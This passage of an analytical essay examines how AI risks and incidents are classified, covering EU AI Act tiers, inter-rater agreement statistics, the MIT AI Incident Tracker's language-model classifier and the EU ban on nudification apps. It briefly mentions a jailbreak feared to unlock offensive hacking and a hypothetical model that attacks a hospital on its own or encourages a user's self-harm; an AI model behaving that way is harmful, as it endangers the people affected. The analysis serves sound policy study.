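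The final Act's separate track for general-purpose models largely matches that proposal, so the 2023 criticism doesn't apply to the Act as a whole.

The Commission's draft guidelines count an all-purpose chatbot as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The draft thus uses foreseeability as evidence of what the provider intended, although the Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. A provider that says too little about its chatbot's uses could therefore have duties in eight areas at once.

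A provider whose terms exclude high-risk uses has no high-risk duties, even if users ignore those terms. Suppose 50 million people in the EU use its chatbot for work, and 1% of them ask it to rank job applicants despite the terms. Half a million people would then be using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose without the provider having any of those duties. The employers among them could legally become providers themselves, but a café owner who pastes ten CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to know this and couldn't produce the technical documentation.

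The duties for general-purpose models fill only some of this gap, because they deal mainly with large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, rather than more ordinary harms such as a café owner's chatbot ranking applicants unfairly. The 10^25-operation threshold can also be hard to apply. In her Verfassungsblog article, Raposo doubts that anyone except a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it. A company that trains a model from scratch can calculate the computing power it used, but one that adapts somebody else's model may not know how much went into the original.

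Providers could show how serious the gap is by sampling conversations, removing personal details and publishing the share that falls within each area of the high-risk list. The purpose test would be adequate if excluded uses turned out to be rare, but if they were common, legislators would have a good reason to attach some duties to the uses a provider can foresee, even if its terms of service exclude them. The final guidelines may clarify whether the present Act already allows this, but only the Court of Justice can settle it.

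### Who may call a risk unacceptable

In June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but soon suspended access because of a US export control directive. Domino and Weedon report that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way round a model's refusals, that could give users offensive hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed this. The government set out no clear process or standard of evidence, and eventually lifted the restrictions. Anthropic then published its own framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

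For a few weeks, a government and a company disagreed about whether a risk was acceptable, and they had no agreed test for settling it. Both had grounds for making the decision. The company knew the most about the model but stood to profit from releasing it. The government was responsible for national security and could enforce its decision, but outsiders couldn't check its reasoning.

Domino and Weedon argue that a company builds a risk taxonomy to serve its own operations, and that publishing it can shape what the rest of society regards as a risk. They apply this argument to the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gasiola and colleagues argue that choosing how to quantify risk is political, and that leaving the choice to providers could result in too many low grades.

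One option is for elected bodies to set the risk grades. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends an AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk and create a new regulator. The committee also objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a problem. It wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best placed to prevent harm.

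Being responsible for a risk is different from having the authority to accept it, though. A developer may well be the right party to fix a fault, as the experts in the Delphi study thought, but that doesn't mean it should decide how much danger is acceptable for its users.

Affected people have the best claim to a say, but existing schemes give them little power. Under HUDERIA, assessors should consider how their own background and position may limit what they notice, and include people who have little influence over a system's design. But an organisation can decide whether to consult these people, and they have no veto. International bodies move slowly and mostly state principles. The UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights, without a vote, on 6 October 2026, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. Such resolutions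 don't bind states or companies.

Suppose a company estimates that a model has a 0.5% chance per year of causing $10 billion of damage. The estimate is a technical matter that outside specialists with access to the tests could check. Deciding whether 0.5% is low enough is a value judgment, and the company's technical knowledge gives it no special authority there, since most of the damage would fall on people who don't share its profits. A legislature or an accountable regulator should therefore set the limit, much as HSE does for industrial risks. The company would still run the tests, and an independent body would check them.

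The Fable 5 order supports the objection that governments can be slow, badly informed or arbitrary. But the order's main fault was the lack of a procedure, which a statute could supply. The statute would have to name the body that can stop a release, state what evidence that body needs and how long an order lasts, and give the company a quick appeal.

To help establish how urgent such a law is, an outside evaluator could grade each model before release, using the company's test results but without knowing the company's own grade. If the two grades usually matched, self-grading would be less worrying than its critics suppose, although the public would still have had no part in setting the limit. If the company's grades were regularly lower than the evaluator's, there would be little reason to let the company keep the final decision.

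## Whether different people reach the same classification

Comparing a company's grade with an outside evaluator's is informative only if two careful evaluators would usually give the same grade. Otherwise, a gap between the grades could come from the company's self-interest or from a vague scale. Similarly, a rise in "severe" incidents means little if it depends on who did the grading. Researchers therefore have several people classify the same cases separately and measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often their answers match.

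### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same answer. But some answers would match by chance, and exact agreement treats all mismatches alike. If one person classifies a system as prohibited, the mismatch counts the same whether the other classifies it as high-risk or minimal-risk.

Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for both problems when the categories have an order. Number the grades from lowest to highest, take the gap between two people's grades for each case, and square it. Then

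kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed ÷ average squared gap expected by chance).

The gap expected by chance is calculated by pairing every grade one person gave with every grade the other gave, regardless of the case. Textbooks also divide each squared gap by the largest possible one, but the divisor cancels out, so kappa is the same. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative number means less than that.

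Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each sort ten incidents into four legal tiers, from 1 (minimal) to 4 (unacceptable).

| Incident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Ben and Cara each match Ana on eight of the ten incidents, so exact agreement is 80% for both pairs. Ben's two mismatches are one tier each, which gives an average squared gap of (1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.2. Cara's are three tiers each, which gives (9 + 9) ÷ 10 = 1.8. Ben and Cara used each tier as often as Ana did, so the average squared gap expected by chance is 1.68 for both pairs. Kappa is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.68 = 0.88 for Ana and Ben, but 1 − 1.8 ÷ 1.68 = −0.07 for Ana and Cara.

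Kappa can also be low when people rarely disagree. If two people grade the same ten incidents, and each gives nine a 1 and one a 2 but they choose different incidents for the 2, they agree on 80% of the incidents and kappa is −0.11. Kappa is low because people who almost always give the same grade would agree about that often by chance, so it helps to look at both kappa and the percentage of agreement.

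### How the MIT tracker classifies incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, because there are too many for people to review carefully. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. The model assigns each incident a cause under the MIT causal taxonomy, one of seven domains (such as discrimination or malicious use), a narrower subdomain, severity ratings and an EU AI Act tier.

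*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method, which used two requests to the model. The first produced a summary of the incident, a list of harms, and the domain, subdomain and cause. The second produced the severity ratings from the structured list of harms alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision so that people could trace its mistakes.

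Like the scale in the Delphi study, the tracker's severity scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The model applies it separately to each type of harm, and "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. Levels aren't meant to be equivalent across types, so a 4 for privacy isn't necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm. The original ten types, which include physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement and harm to democratic norms, came from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13, with the addition of psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

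In early spot-checks, Mylius estimated that the tool's severity rating differed by one or two points from a human evaluator's in roughly 20% of incidents. These differences were more common for qualitative types of harm than for quantitative ones. A few were much larger, some of them because the reports were sparse or inconsistent.

### Two reviewers, eight models and ten incidents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. They used the same instructions as the model and only the evidence in the original reports. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the legal tier, which are "fair" and "moderate" respectively by a common rule of thumb.

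The reviewers then discussed their differences and reached a consensus on every rating. The researchers compared eight language models with this consensus, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. They used kappa to measure agreement on the two classifications with ordered categories, and exact agreement for the other three. The last column of the table shows whether the models agreed with the consensus more or less than the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

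| Classification | Ratings per reviewer | Models compared with the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 100 (ten types of harm per incident) | Several higher, most clearly Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
| EU AI Act tier | 10 | The models' weakest result, with four below zero |
| Cause | 30 (entity, intent and timing) | All eight clearly higher |
| Domain | 10 | Mostly similar, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly higher |
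| Subdomain | 10 | Similar, with some models lower by about one incident |

The four models that did worse than chance on the legal tier were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma was among the best at rating severity, so skill at one classification evidently doesn't carry over to another. Across all the models and instructions tested, the errors were fairly evenly split, with 43% too high and 57% too low.

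The researchers next tried to improve the instructions for the legal tier. They had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially where a model disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications. They tested each separately and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

Opus 4.6 also had the highest consistency, averaging 94% across three runs on the same incidents, while Haiku 4.5 averaged 69%. Consistency is useful in a database, but it does not measure accuracy, because a model that called every system high-risk would score 100%.

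Ten incidents can show little more than that the method is worth testing further. If two people match on seven incidents out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 35% to 93%. Narrowing that interval to five percentage points either side would take more than 300 incidents. The 100 severity ratings are not 100 independent data points, because they describe only ten incidents and a confusing report can affect all ten of its ratings. The sample also wasn't random. It included at least one incident from each domain, which gave rare domains more weight than they have in the full database.

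The result for the improved instructions is weaker still, because Opus 4.6 used the models' errors on these ten incidents to propose changes to the instructions, then classified the same ten again. Some of the clarifications may work only for those cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges this and plans a larger study that will set aside some human-reviewed incidents for testing.

The comparison with people also favours the models. Suppose two reviewers and a model each choose the right domain for 80% of incidents, their mistakes are independent, and no two of them choose the same wrong domain for an incident. The reviewers will agree with each other on 64% of incidents. If discussion then removes all the reviewers' mistakes, the model will match their consensus on 80%. It will appear to beat the human level by 16 points, although it is only as accurate as each reviewer. A fairer test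 would compare the model with each reviewer's answers before the discussion.

According to the tracker's website, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. For severity, that is a low standard if other experts agree as little as these two did. The pilot also covered only the ten original types of harm, so it doesn't show how reliably anyone can rate the three newer ones.

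### Classifying systems under the AI Act

News reports are a poor basis for choosing a legal tier because reporters seldom mention the provider's intended purpose. People who work on a system should find the task easier. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Each answered a series of questions based on the Act in a web tool, which then gave the tier. Eleven classified a real system from their own jobs while researchers watched, and the other 67 used the tool alone.

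The observed employees had trouble at several points:

- They often couldn't tell whether their product met the Act's definition of an AI system.
- They found "safety component" hard to apply. The machinery rules define it differently, so someone who knows those rules could misapply the term without noticing.
- They struggled to judge whether one of the 20 product laws in Annex I covered their system and required an independent assessment.
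- When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several of them imagined how somebody might misuse the system instead of considering what it was for.

The last mistake often led to a wrong classification. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, because two people who both made this mistake could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

People who had a clear idea of their system's purpose answered more confidently than those whose system was unfinished or had many functions. Among the 67 who worked alone, definitions and worked examples were the most popular forms of help. Only six people opened the contact details for an expert, but access to an expert got the highest typical rating in the survey afterwards. Links to the text of the law helped least. Twenty-one of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about product laws.

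Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty but didn't calculate how often people chose the right tier. The employees also classified different systems, so the study can't show how often two people would agree. Some of the obstacles may be smaller now. The Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, and the 2026 amendment changed the rules on safety components and machinery.

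Measuring accuracy requires an answer key. To make one, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, had a language model write 339 short scenarios, each to fit a given risk tier, following rules the researchers had drawn from the Act. A different, fairly small model then looked up relevant articles and classified the scenarios. In the table, precision is the share of the model's answers for a tier that match the key, recall is the share of that tier's scenarios that the model assigned to it, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

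| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model did well on the top two tiers but recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios. Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the Act, which lists prohibited and high-risk uses in detail but doesn't clearly define the lower two tiers.

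That is partly right, but their choices probably contributed. Their key places a system in the limited-risk tier if it triggers either the transparency duties in Article 50 or the data governance rules in Article 10, although Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. They also told the model to consider privacy, possible misuse and civil liberties, which could make almost any system seem to pose more than minimal risk. Under the Act, the lower tiers differ mainly in whether the transparency duties apply.

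One model wrote the scenarios and another classified them, so the scores measure how well the second model identified the tier each scenario was written to fit. Even the answer key doesn't give a clear tier for some scenarios. One of these, about a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote, could be high-risk or prohibited. Davvetas and colleagues say legal experts still need to validate the dataset.

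Human experts can disagree about such cases too. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested TERE4AI, a tool that reads a system's documentation, proposes a legal tier and drafts requirements based on the Act. Five AI ethics experts reviewed its results for two open-source systems. All five considered the first, which ranks job applicants' résumés, high-risk.

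The second system marks out structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. TERE4AI rated it high-risk because it counted the predictions as biometric categorisation. Three of the five experts also chose high-risk, but one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts gave the same answer. Two experts commented that the documentation alone didn't support the rule behind TERE4AI's rating, though one of them had also chosen high-risk.

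The researchers picked this system because its classification was debatable, so the split doesn't show how common such disagreements are. The experts weren't lawyers, and they saw the facts the tool had proposed before giving their own view, which may have made them agree more.

The same experts rated 37 of the drafted requirements from 1 to 5, and almost every score was a 4 or 5. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa that works for any number of raters, was −0.13 for correctness. Yet in 91% of the pairs of scores, both scores were 4 or higher or both were 3 or lower. Alpha was low mostly because the scores varied little and some experts rated more generously than others.

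A language model acting as a judge matched the experts' majority verdict on the correctness of all 37 requirements. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues note that a judge that rated everything highly would have done just as well. A test of a classifier, human or machine, therefore needs a fair number of cases in which the usual answer is wrong.

### Why careful people disagree

Low agreement could mean that the categories are vague, that the reports leave out important facts, or that people weigh the same facts differently. Better definitions can clarify vague categories, but they won't supply missing facts. Neither better definitions nor more facts will make people agree on how much privacy matters compared with money.

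Abercrombie and colleagues mostly treated disagreement as a sign of poor definitions. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members of their working group made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. For each incident, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, and drew a diagram of everyone's choices so the group could find and rewrite the definitions that caused disagreement. They expected alpha to rise as the taxonomy improved, but never to reach 1, which would mean perfect agreement.

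This is a good way to find ambiguous wording. But alpha could also rise because the members had learned how their colleagues interpret the categories, and people outside the group hadn't yet tried them. Similarly, when coders settle their differences by discussion, as Li and colleagues did with their 499 incidents, the final labels may be better, but they don't show how often a newcomer would choose the same ones.

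A scale can also lack a suitable level for a harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied criteria for reporting incidents to ten cases. Two of these were the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, which made about 6,700 images an hour at its peak, and psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. By the severity scale's numerical descriptions, neither case reached level 4 for any single type of harm, although regulators had treated both as severe. The scale had no descriptions for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity.

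The grade also depended on what counted as one incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single deepfake might score 2 or 3, while millions of them together might score 4 or 5. Two raters reading the same report could therefore differ by two levels if one graded a single deepfake and the other graded the whole episode. Telling raters which to grade would remove that disagreement.

Missing facts are harder to deal with, because two people who guess differently about them will disagree even if the categories are clear. When the German appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* sorted AI systems by legal tier in 2023, a lack of detail about some systems contributed to unclear classifications. For incidents, a rater may have to guess how much money a victim lost or what a company designed its product to do.

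None of these studies isolates differences in values, but such differences surely exist. Suppose someone publishes a sexualised deepfake of one woman, who loses no money and isn't physically hurt. One rater may call the harm minor because it affects one person, while another calls it severe because of what it does to her dignity. They agree on what happened, and neither has misread the scale. If they disagreed about the legal tier, a court could decide which answer was right, but no one has that authority over severity in general.

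A larger study could separate these causes by varying the instructions and the evidence. Researchers could have several people classify each of about 300 incidents for which court records or company documents exist. Some raters would see only the news report and others the full file. Half of each group would get the original definitions, and the other half would get clarified ones developed on other incidents. All raters would write down the main facts, such as the number of victims and the system's purpose, before choosing a grade.

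| Main cause of disagreement | What the study would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague categories | Agreement rises with the clarified definitions, even without the full file | Rewrite the definitions and add examples |
| Thin reports | Agreement rises with the full file, and raters who saw only the news report recorded different facts | Collect more evidence, and allow "not enough information" as an answer |
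| Different values | Raters record the same facts and understand the scale, but some consistently grade certain harms higher | Publish the range of grades |
| Carelessness | Raters change their own answers when they repeat the task a month later | Training, or more raters per incident |

The raters should include lawyers, engineers and people from groups the incidents affected, since two AI researchers may share values that others don't. Incidents with court records are probably more serious than average, so the results might not apply to minor ones.

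Some of the material for the new study already exists. Two annotators independently code every incident in CSET's classification, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* shows one annotator's answers separately. Researchers could compare the two sets of answers to find the categories on which the annotators disagree most, and focus the study on those.

If differences in values explain much of the disagreement over severity, a single consensus grade would hide that disagreement. A database could instead report that, for example, three raters called a harm minor and two called it severe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests a similar approach for domains, in which a model would score the relevance of each of the seven instead of choosing one. Reporting separate severity ratings would make trends harder to summarise, but users could see whether a rise in severe incidents depended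 on one strict rater.

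## How the same cases fare under different schemes

People who agree on the facts of a case can still label it differently if they use different schemes. The MIT AI Incident Tracker gives each of its 1,600 incidents a cause, severity ratings and a legal tier, so it is one way to compare the labels. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of the incidents had an intentional cause. About 5% would fall into the AI Act's prohibited tier and 26% into its high-risk tier.

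An earlier version of the page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, gave different figures for the tiers.

| | Earlier page | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 3% | 5% |
| High-risk | 35% | 26% |
| Intentional | 51% | About half |
| Before deployment | 2% | 2% |
| Total incidents | About 1,217 | 1,600 |

The earlier total of about 1,217 incidents is estimated from two figures on the page: the 426 incidents involving malicious actors and their 35% share of the dataset.

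MIT gives no reason for the change, but new incidents alone are unlikely to explain it. Going by the percentages, the number of high-risk incidents fell from about 426 to about 416, although the tracker added nearly 400 incidents in the meantime. Either almost none of the additions were high-risk, or the tool moved some older incidents to another tier. The prohibited tier grew from about 37 incidents to about 80. If the additions accounted for all of that growth, about 11% of them would be in the prohibited tier, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* gives a share of 4% for 2025.

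A change in the tool is therefore the more likely cause, and the tool has changed before. The *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) describes changes to how the tool processed reports, after which it reclassified the whole dataset. The same update replaced the 0 to 10 severity scale with a 1 to 5 scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative announced another full reclassification on 30 June 2026, but that can't explain the fall from 35% to 26%, because the page already had the new figures in May. Whatever the cause, the fall isn't evidence that high-risk systems have become safer.

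The share of intentional harm depends heavily on which incidents a dataset contains. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in applications built on language models, attributes 15% of them to intentional abuse, 76% to flaws in the model and 9% to other technical flaws. The tracker covers all kinds of AI, and about half of its incidents involve video, voice or image generators, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Similarly, TechRound reports that Cybernews counted 179 deepfake incidents among the 346 that the AI Incident Database logged in 2025. People usually make deepfakes on purpose, but a chatbot can give a wrong answer without anyone intending it. Both datasets also miss many incidents, because journalists cover only some of them and, as TIME notes, not all of those reach the database.

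### Deliberate harm in the lower tiers

The tracker's charts let users filter incidents by tier, severity and causing actor together, but MIT's written findings give only separate totals. Those totals still show that many intentional incidents must be in the lower tiers. The top two tiers hold 31% of incidents, and about 50% of incidents are intentional. Even if every incident in the top two tiers were intentional, the remaining intentional incidents would make up 19% of all incidents, so at least 38% of intentional incidents (19 ÷ 50) must be in a lower tier. If intent and tier were unrelated, the figure would be 69%.

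The written findings don't give the share of incidents at each severity level, so they don't allow a similar calculation. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from news reports, may eventually allow a fuller comparison of causes and tiers. It assigns each incident one AI Act tier and one of eight causal types, which combine two options each for entity, intent and timing. Unlike MIT's original taxonomy, it has no "other" option, so a harm that a person and an AI system caused together has to be attributed to just one of them.

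This pattern most likely arises because the Act bases its tiers on a system's intended purpose. *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024) gives a typical summary of the Act, placing chatbots and image generators in the limited-risk tier and recruitment tools in the high-risk tier. An ordinary voice-cloning tool has only transparency duties even when a criminal deliberately uses it to steal money, while recruitment software that ranks women too low is high-risk even if the employer intends no harm.

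The 38% minimum is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The tool assigns tiers from news reports, which seldom mention a provider's intended purpose, so some of the low tiers could be mistakes. In the *Timeline*, the prohibited share rose every year from 2022 to 2025, and the intentional share also rose. This may be because more people used systems built for banned purposes. But the tool may also have classified products as prohibited because people used them maliciously, a mistake that several employees made in Schnitzer and colleagues' study.

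The tracker has recorded each AI system's primary goal since June 2025, so researchers could use its records to test whether its legal tiers follow a system's purpose or the harm done. They could separate the fraud incidents that involved ordinary tools from those that involved tools built for fraud. If tiers follow purpose, the ordinary tools should have low tiers however much money the victims lost. If their tiers rise with the losses instead, the tiers measure harm rather than legal risk.

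### Four cases in one table

The table classifies four hypothetical cases. Its path categories come from Gipiškis and colleagues, who count harm from using an output as direct. Its actor categories come from the MIT causal taxonomy, and its five severity levels come from MIT's Delphi study. The entries are interpretations, since these exact cases don't appear in any of the schemes.

| Case | Path | Causing actor | Severity | Company rule | AI Act |
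|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An app makes nude images of real people | Direct, through a user's request | Human, intentional | Minor to substantial for one victim, higher for mass production | Usage policy | Prohibited since 2 December 2026 |
| A general chatbot encourages a user's self-harm | Direct, through the user's own act | AI, unintentional | Substantial if one person dies | Usage policy and the model's safety training | Transparency duties, unless it manipulates users or exploits their vulnerabilities |
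| A hiring assistant built on a general model ranks some groups too low | Direct, through the employer's decision | AI, unintentional, or human if a report blames the developer | Minor for one applicant, substantial if widespread | Usage policy, perhaps with human review | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| A frontier model has a top cyber rating | No harm yet | Human for misuse, AI if the model acts alone | Possibly severe or catastrophic | "Critical" under OpenAI's framework | No tier for the model, but systemic-risk duties |

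The cases rank differently from column to column. A death linked to a chatbot can be more severe than a rejected job application, yet the chatbot is in a lighter legal tier than the hiring system. The model with the greatest potential for damage has no legal tier.

### How nude-image apps became illegal

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared government and company policies and found that only Stability AI's policy explicitly covered non-consensual nudity, such as fake nude images. Stability AI makes image generators, so it had more reason to consider this than a company that sold only text models. Other companies could have acted against such images under broader bans on sexual content or crime.

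The AI Act had no specific rule either. An app that made fake nudes from people's photographs was an image generator, so its main duty under the Act would have been to add a machine-readable mark showing that the pictures were artificial, which does little for the person pictured.

Other EU laws dealt with the images after publication. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) argues that this left victims to find and report the images, while the strictest duties applied only to the largest platforms. Much of the material is on small sites, often outside the EU. The EU rules also set no fixed deadline for removal, whereas new US and UK rules require it within 48 hours.

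Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, 46 of them women, or about one in six women members. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online at the time, about 3% of women members. The 50 also include members linked to search results whose content may have disappeared or may never have existed. The audit is still good evidence that people target women in politics.

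The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act contained no ban on nudification tools. The European Parliament added one, mainly at the urging of the liberal group Renew Europe, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Ease AI Red Tape*. The Record's *European Council includes ban on nudification tools in its proposal* reported that national governments had also put a ban in their negotiating position. The two sides reached a deal in May 2026, and the Parliament approved it in June.

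The European Union explains the ban in the law's introductory paragraphs, citing the widespread use of these systems since the original Act and calling the images sexual violence, particularly against women. It doesn't name any one product, though the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok is the kind of development it describes. Legislators judged the practice serious enough to ban. They didn't have to calculate the expected harm or show that it had passed a numerical limit.

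The new text covers intimate material that depicts identifiable people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, without explicit consent | Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and people whom nobody can identify |
| Changing a picture so that it exposes more of a person's intimate parts | Changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture |
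| Intimate pictures made with an app for trying on clothes, if the person didn't consent | The same app with consent, or one that leaves intimate parts covered |
| Child sexual abuse material | Authorised police work and safety testing, where national law provides a defence |

Doctors may also use such systems in an emergency when a patient can't consent. A person must consent to the particular material being made, so someone who agreed to pose for a photograph hasn't agreed to an AI-generated nude.

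The ban covers apps intended for this material, as well as general image generators that can foreseeably make it and lack adequate safeguards. The law's suggested safeguards are cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Regulators must therefore decide how many failures to allow, since a filter that stopped 99.9% of a million attempts would still let through 1,000 illegal pictures.

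The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers need technical safeguards before they can offer such systems in the EU (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). But companies have to comply before they have final guidance, because the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

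The ban also has gaps. The Act doesn't apply to people who use AI only for personal purposes, so a teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate would be subject to other laws instead. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover "gateway" sites, which put a politician's biography or portrait beside links to these apps. They found 22 members of the Parliament featured on such sites. The ban may not cover a site that only links to an app, because the site doesn't obviously place an AI system on the market.

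The maximum fine, as for other prohibited practices, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher amount, while small and medium-sized ones face the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small app company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which might not deter it if it is profitable and based abroad. An order to withdraw the app could matter more, if a regulator can enforce it.

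Suppose somebody used the same app to make the same kind of picture of two people, one on 1 December and the other on 2 December. Both victims would suffer the same harm, and an MIT coder would record a human, intentional cause both times, but the legal tier would be different. The reasons for the ban had built up over years, but the change in tier was a political decision.

The decision could also affect the tracker. In Li and colleagues' collection of 499 generative AI incidents, 46 (9%) involved sexualisation. Not all of them would meet the conditions of the new ban, but if MIT's tool applied the amended Act to old incidents, the prohibited share could rise well above 5% without any change in how people used AI.

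### The chatbot, the hiring assistant and the frontier model

*RealHarm* lists encouraging self-harm and failing to direct users to professional help among the hazards of language-model applications. If a user dies after such a conversation, the Delphi scale rates the harm "substantial". If the user survives in great distress, the rating is less certain, because scales like this describe psychological harm poorly.

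Company policies often ban content that promotes self-harm. *AIR 2024* cites this as an example of a danger that appeared in companies' policies but not in governments' rules, which were too general to mention it. But a usage policy mainly restricts what users may do. In this case the user has broken no rule and the chatbot's reply is at fault, so the company needs to train and monitor the model better.

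The AI Act's transparency duties would do little here, since the user probably already knew the chatbot was a machine. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people could matter more. A company that designed a companion chatbot to keep lonely teenagers talking regardless of the harm would come much closer to violating them than one whose chatbot gave a single terrible answer.

The hiring assistant is in a higher tier because recruitment is on the Act's list. Each applicant may lose only one job opportunity, and many will never know why. The case for strict duties is that employers have power over people's livelihoods and one faulty ranking system can affect thousands of applicants in the same way.

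The bias can be hard to find without data such as applicants' ethnic origin, whose use EU law normally restricts. The 2026 amendment lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if nothing else will work, but they must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so the assistant's higher tier gives applicants little extra protection until then.

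The frontier model has harmed nobody yet, so there is nothing to record in an incident database. How an assessor codes the cause depends on the scenario they have in mind. The cause is human and intentional if a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, but it is AI if the model attacks the hospital by itself while pursuing some other goal.

OpenAI's "Critical" grade doesn't depend on either account. The AI Act has no equivalent tier, but its systemic-risk duties apply to any model trained with enough computing power, whatever its cyber rating.

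### What AIR 2024 found

*AIR 2024* was an early attempt to combine governments' and companies' lists of risks into one scheme. Its researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the US and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers. They worked line by line, without using language models, and sorted similar risks into 314 detailed categories. They arranged these under 45 broader categories, which they grouped into 16 and then four.

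The researchers combined the 16 company documents into 13 sets. Coverage of the 45 broader categories was uneven.

| Category | Sets of company policies that named it |
|---|---|
| Privacy violations, harassment, other crimes | All 13 |
| Child sexual abuse content | 12 |
| Unsafe operation of autonomous systems | 6 |
| Non-consensual nudity | 1 (Stability AI) |
| Deterring people from taking part in democracy | 1 (OpenAI, 2024) |
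| Disempowering workers | None |

Policies that share a broad category can still differ in the details. Every set of policies mentioned harassment, for example, but no company named more than six of the 11 kinds that *AIR 2024* lists, such as bullying and threats. Missing categories are also hard to interpret, because a policy that bans anything illegal may cover a risk without naming it.

The comparison of governments found several shared concerns, including automated decisions, privacy and discrimination. The paper counts seven categories common to the EU, the US and China, but lists ten. For the EU, it found 23 categories when it included the laws' non-binding introductory paragraphs, but only seven that carried mandatory requirements under the AI Act. Counting the risks a law mentions can therefore greatly overstate what it requires.

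Companies named more risks than governments did. *AIR 2024* infers from this that governments may be able to add requirements without adding to some companies' burden. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a usage policy mostly restricts customers and costs little to write, while a legal duty to prevent the same harm could require testing, staff and product changes.

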